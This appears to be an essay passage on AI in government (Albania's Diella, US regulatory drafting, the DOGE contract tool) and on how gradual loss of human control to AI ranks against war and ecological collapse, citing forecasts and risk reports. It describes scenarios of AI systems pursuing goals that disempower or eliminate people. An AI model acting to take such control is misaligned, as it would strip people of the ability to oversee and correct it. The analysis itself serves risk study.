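In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts, to free them from corruption. Diella had previously helped citizens use government services online. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for the system, so he could presumably overrule it. When the government announced the appointment, it gave few details of any other human oversight. The people who choose the system's data and instructions can still be bribed.

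ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations and had already used AI to help write an unpublished aviation rule. Department staff can still rewrite a draft, the public can normally comment on it, and courts can strike down the final rule. These safeguards depend on people reading the rule carefully. If the department also used AI to summarise the comments, a rule could pass through the whole process even though very few people had studied it.

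AI has also helped officials decide which contracts to cancel. In 2025, a member of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team wrote a program that used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. It marked more than 2,000 of them as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) found that the program read only the beginning of each document and valued some contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. Staff could reject its suggestions, and its creator said nobody should follow them without checking.

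In each case, people kept the formal power to overrule the AI, but using that power takes time and expertise. A department that employs fewer people because AI does the drafting will have fewer people who might notice an illegal instruction and object to it.

### How researchers could test the claim

No government has yet stopped needing its people, but researchers could study local governments that already depend less on residents for taxes. Some American counties, such as Loudoun County in Virginia, collect a large share of their taxes from data centres. Researchers could compare them with similar counties to see whether officials become slower to answer residents, or whether spending shifts from schools to whatever the companies want. If nothing changed, that would suggest elections and state laws are enough to protect residents, at least in a county that still needs human police and officials.

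Researchers could also compare police forces that automate at different times. If protests of the same size and popularity won fewer concessions after the police needed fewer officers, a likely explanation would be that there were fewer people who could refuse orders, though researchers would have to rule out others, such as a change of government. In public administration, they could insert illegal instructions into realistic exercises and compare how often teams with many officials and teams that rely on AI report them.

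The most informative cases would be countries where elections and the government's dependence on its citizens would lead it to treat them differently. If an autocracy came to rely on AI for its income and automated its police, but kept paying for hospitals and schools for people who could no longer threaten it, that would be strong evidence against the claim that governments serve people only because they need them. The claim would look much more convincing if an old democracy with the same source of income and automated police began to ignore election results or court rulings and its citizens could not stop it.

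## How the risk is ranked against ecological collapse and war

Such tests could take decades, and in the meantime governments and donors have to decide how much attention loss of control deserves compared with dangers that almost everyone recognises. People who have tried to rank these dangers disagree partly about the facts and partly about what to measure, because a danger can kill millions every decade and still have almost no chance of ending civilisation.

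### Harari's three threats

Yuval Noah Harari has named roughly the same three threats for years. In 2019 they were nuclear war, climate change and technological disruption, and he said that AI and biotechnology "could destroy what it means to be human", according to Euronews (2019). Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, replaced climate change with "ecological collapse" and focused on technology because the other two were already familiar. He did not say how likely each threat was. The threats involve different kinds of loss, since people could survive technological disruption and still lose what he wants to protect.

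By 2025 he ranked AI first. A blogger's Chinese summary of his Tokyo lecture that May says he considered AI a much higher priority than nuclear war, because everyone agrees that nobody would win such a war, while the promised benefits of AI are so large that people find it hard to guard against it.

Harari repeated part of this argument in London on October 5, 2026, in a conversation published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He said that people decide whether nuclear energy produces electricity or destroys a city, but AI can make decisions by itself. He thinks people are still in control but could lose it very quickly if they choose badly. His argument is a good reason to treat AI as a different kind of danger, but not to rank it first, because a new danger can be less likely than an old one. AI may also be less dangerous than a missile that can't be recalled,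 as long as people can switch the AI off.

### Ord's odds

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, and at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He has explained the AI figure as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they don't come through it safely. Someone who now put the first probability at 90% and kept the second would get 18%.

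These estimates are one philosopher's judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". But even if his estimate for AI were ten times too high, the corrected figure would still be ten times his estimate for nuclear war.

Ord's estimates count any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a world where people lived on without any power could qualify. But his 1 in 10 estimate covers only unaligned AI. If people lost control to obedient AI, or a dictator used it to rule forever, that would fall under the other man-made risks he estimated separately. His figure is therefore not the chance of gradual disempowerment.

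In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions scenario. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the most extreme outcomes less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

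Some changes in AI raised the risk and others lowered it. Companies were racing harder, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Language models had also learned a great deal about human values from text, and they weren't inherently agents that pursued goals. The last point is less reassuring now that companies sell them as agents. Ord didn't publish new odds, because none of the risks had changed enough to alter such round numbers.

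### What forecasters expect

The most systematic comparison is a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half the participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of short-term forecasting, and the rest were experts on particular risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they answered 59 questions. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with people of their own type, then debated them in mixed groups before revising their answers.

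The institute published the results in 2023. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median forecasts for 2100 were roughly these:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
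| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.6% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The experts ranked AI first for both. Neither measure covers outcomes in which people lose control but don't die.

Months of debate did little to bring superforecasters and AI experts closer to agreement, and it isn't obvious which group to trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. This gives some reason to favour the experts, though someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous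 it is.

Experts are also a biased sample, because people who worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. The others may have become worried by learning about the arguments, or may have learned about them because they were already worried.

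More recent expert forecasts are lower than some public statements suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026).

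The wording of such estimates also affects which outcomes they cover. Anderson reports that Dario Amodei saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes the same estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction. A world in which people lived comfortably but had no say in how it was run might fit Amodei's words, but not the Institute's description.

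### Lists from institutions and the public

In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked threats by their effect on health. It used disability-adjusted life years, which count the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that obesity had the largest avoidable burden, at 23.1 billion years between 2025 and 2100. Climate change and conventional war were among the 15 threats above a billion years. The commission treated nuclear war and malicious use of AI separately, as the only two with "extinction potential" this century.

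*Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage from the commission's report in which AI systems develop goals that lead to "human disempowerment or elimination". Of these two outcomes, only elimination would necessarily show up in a measure of health. If AI governed people well and cured their diseases, their burden of lost years would fall even as they lost influence, so relative disempowerment could register as an improvement.

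For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts and leaders rated how severe they expected 33 risks to be. Over two years, they ranked economic confrontation between states first and misinformation second, ahead of extreme weather and armed conflict. *The Lancet* cites the same order in HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026). "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. In the ten-year ranking, extreme weather, the collapse of ecosystems and critical changes to the Earth's systems took the top three places, and armed conflict dropped out of the top ten.

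This survey measures the worries of a well-connected group. It also splits loss of control across several entries, including misinformation, inequality and the erosion of civic freedoms, so no single entry's rank shows how seriously respondents take it.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* combines several dangers in a single Doomsday Clock, which therefore can't show which is worst. In January 2026, it moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The accompanying statement discusses nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI.

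*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025) has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids, but none on loss of human control over the economy or culture. It covers AI only in military decision-making.

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them. It therefore considers how many people already work on a problem and how easy it is to solve, as well as how bad it could be. On this basis it has long ranked risks from advanced AI near the top and climate change lower down. It also considers gradual disempowerment potentially very important.

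The public has tended to rank war first. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 what was most likely to cause human extinction, about 42% chose nuclear war and only about 4% chose AI. Opinion may have shifted since then, as AI has become much more capable and familiar. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, though they could want this without thinking AI is worse than war.

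### How a different measure reverses the order

A rough calculation shows how much the ranking depends on the measure. It assumes a 1% chance, invented for this example, that gradual loss of control becomes an existential catastrophe by 2100. For nuclear war and climate change, it uses Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 each, applied to the same period.

Another way to rank the risks is by expected deaths over the next ten years. Cribb reports that the Lancet Commission's model predicts 81 million deaths from conventional war by 2100, or about 11 million a decade if they are spread evenly. A 1% chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people would add another million expected deaths. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050, and the same rate over the next ten years would mean 2.5 million. Gradual loss of control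 might kill nobody in that time, since its early stages could be pleasant.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Expected deaths in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of control to AI | 1% | About 0 |
| War | 0.1% | About 12 million |
| Climate change | 0.1% | About 2.5 million |

AI comes first in one column and last in the other, although both describe the same world. The order also depends on what each category includes. Outdoor air pollution kills about 4 million people a year, so counting it alongside climate change would bring deaths from ecological damage to more than 40 million and put that category first.

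Adding sudden extinction to the AI row would matter just as much. If the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100 were spread evenly over the century, it would come to about 0.05% a decade, or 4 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. AI would then rank between war and climate change. The experts' 3% would mean about 31 million expected deaths and put AI first. Anyone using this measure therefore has to choose between the two groups' forecasts.

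### The case for putting war or ecology first

War and ecological damage are known to kill, but gradual disempowerment has no similar record because no society has gone through it. Scientists can measure rising temperatures and shrinking habitats, and they understand how greenhouse gases trap heat. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities. According to Cribb, the Lancet Commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010.

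Known mechanisms also make it easier to find remedies. Governments have replaced coal plants and dismantled nuclear warheads. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Someone with limited money might reasonably fund a working remedy for a smaller danger over research that may never find one for a larger danger.

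People who are being harmed now also have a moral claim. A family that loses its home in a flood this year needs help whatever the odds of an AI catastrophe in 2080. People who doubt that future lives should count as much as present ones, or who distrust arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, will find this argument more persuasive than Ord's comparison.

The weakness of this case is that a good record of past harm is little help in judging dangers without precedent. For example, a ranking based on measured deaths would have put nuclear weapons last in 1944, because none had yet been used.

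### The case for putting AI first

The main argument for putting AI first is that people might never recover from losing control, whereas they have rebuilt after every war so far. *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Ord noted in his 2024 talk that there was no known scientific pathway by which a war fought with current arsenals would lead to extinction, nor a solid account of how one could permanently end civilisation. According to Cribb, the Lancet Commission doesn't expect climate change to threaten extinction before the next century.

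Loss of control could be permanent without killing anyone, because the people who wanted to reverse it would no longer have the means. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who described a slow loss of control in 2019, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This would happen faster than gradual disempowerment, but both could be irreversible.

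Ecological damage can be permanent too. Extinct species don't return, and a melted ice sheet could take many thousands of years to form again. However, people in a hotter and poorer world could still decide what to do about it. AI control is only predicted to be permanent, whereas species have already gone extinct.

Neglect is the other main argument. The world invested about $1.9 trillion in dealing with climate change in 2023, so another million dollars would make little difference to the total. Far fewer people work on gradual disempowerment, and some basic questions about it are still unanswered. If each doubling of the money spent on a problem removed a tenth of the remaining risk, a field with $10 million would need only $10 million more to achieve that reduction, while a field with a trillion dollars would need another trillion.

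This reasoning works only if the money funds something useful, and early research on a poorly understood problem might achieve nothing. AI is also not the only neglected danger. The funding withdrawal Ord described left work on nuclear peace short of money as tensions were rising. AI in general is no longer an obscure concern, even if gradual disempowerment still is. AI companies and their investors have started spending heavily on elections, and voters have begun to take notice.

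### How AI, war and ecology affect one another

Some of the worst outcomes would involve more than one of these dangers, although ranking them separately makes it seem that people must choose between them. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that AI could make it easier to start a war and leave commanders less time to think. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved more missiles. If an AI had recommended an immediate response and his superiors had expected him to follow that recommendation, he would have had less opportunity to doubt it.

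Suppose that the chance of nuclear war this century is 10%, and that hasty automation of military command raises it to 12%. The extra two percentage points depend on both hostile nuclear powers and automation, so removing either would eliminate them. A ranking that assigns them only to war understates the danger of AI, while one that assigns them to both counts them twice. The Lancet Commission's estimates have a similar problem, as Dockrill notes that they overlap too much to be added together.

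AI also affects the environment. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and would use almost 3% by 2030. But it also estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut emissions by several times the amount data centres produced. Companies would have to adopt the applications for this purpose, and some of the savings could disappear if cheaper energy led people to use more.

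Loss of control would change how people deal with ecological collapse and war. Clean air laws and arms treaties came about partly because voters and protesters demanded them. If governments stopped needing their citizens, people who wanted a cleaner river or an end to a war might have no way to make their governments act. An AI-run state could still protect the environment and avoid war, perhaps better than people have, but only if its goals or its rulers' goals required it.

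War and ecological collapse can also make loss of human control more likely. War can push a country to automate its army too early, and a government overwhelmed by floods and food shortages might hand decisions to AI. Peace and a stable climate would give people more time to decide how much control to hand over. An agreement between nuclear powers to keep people in charge of launch decisions could make war less likely and preserve some human control, whichever danger its supporters ranked first.
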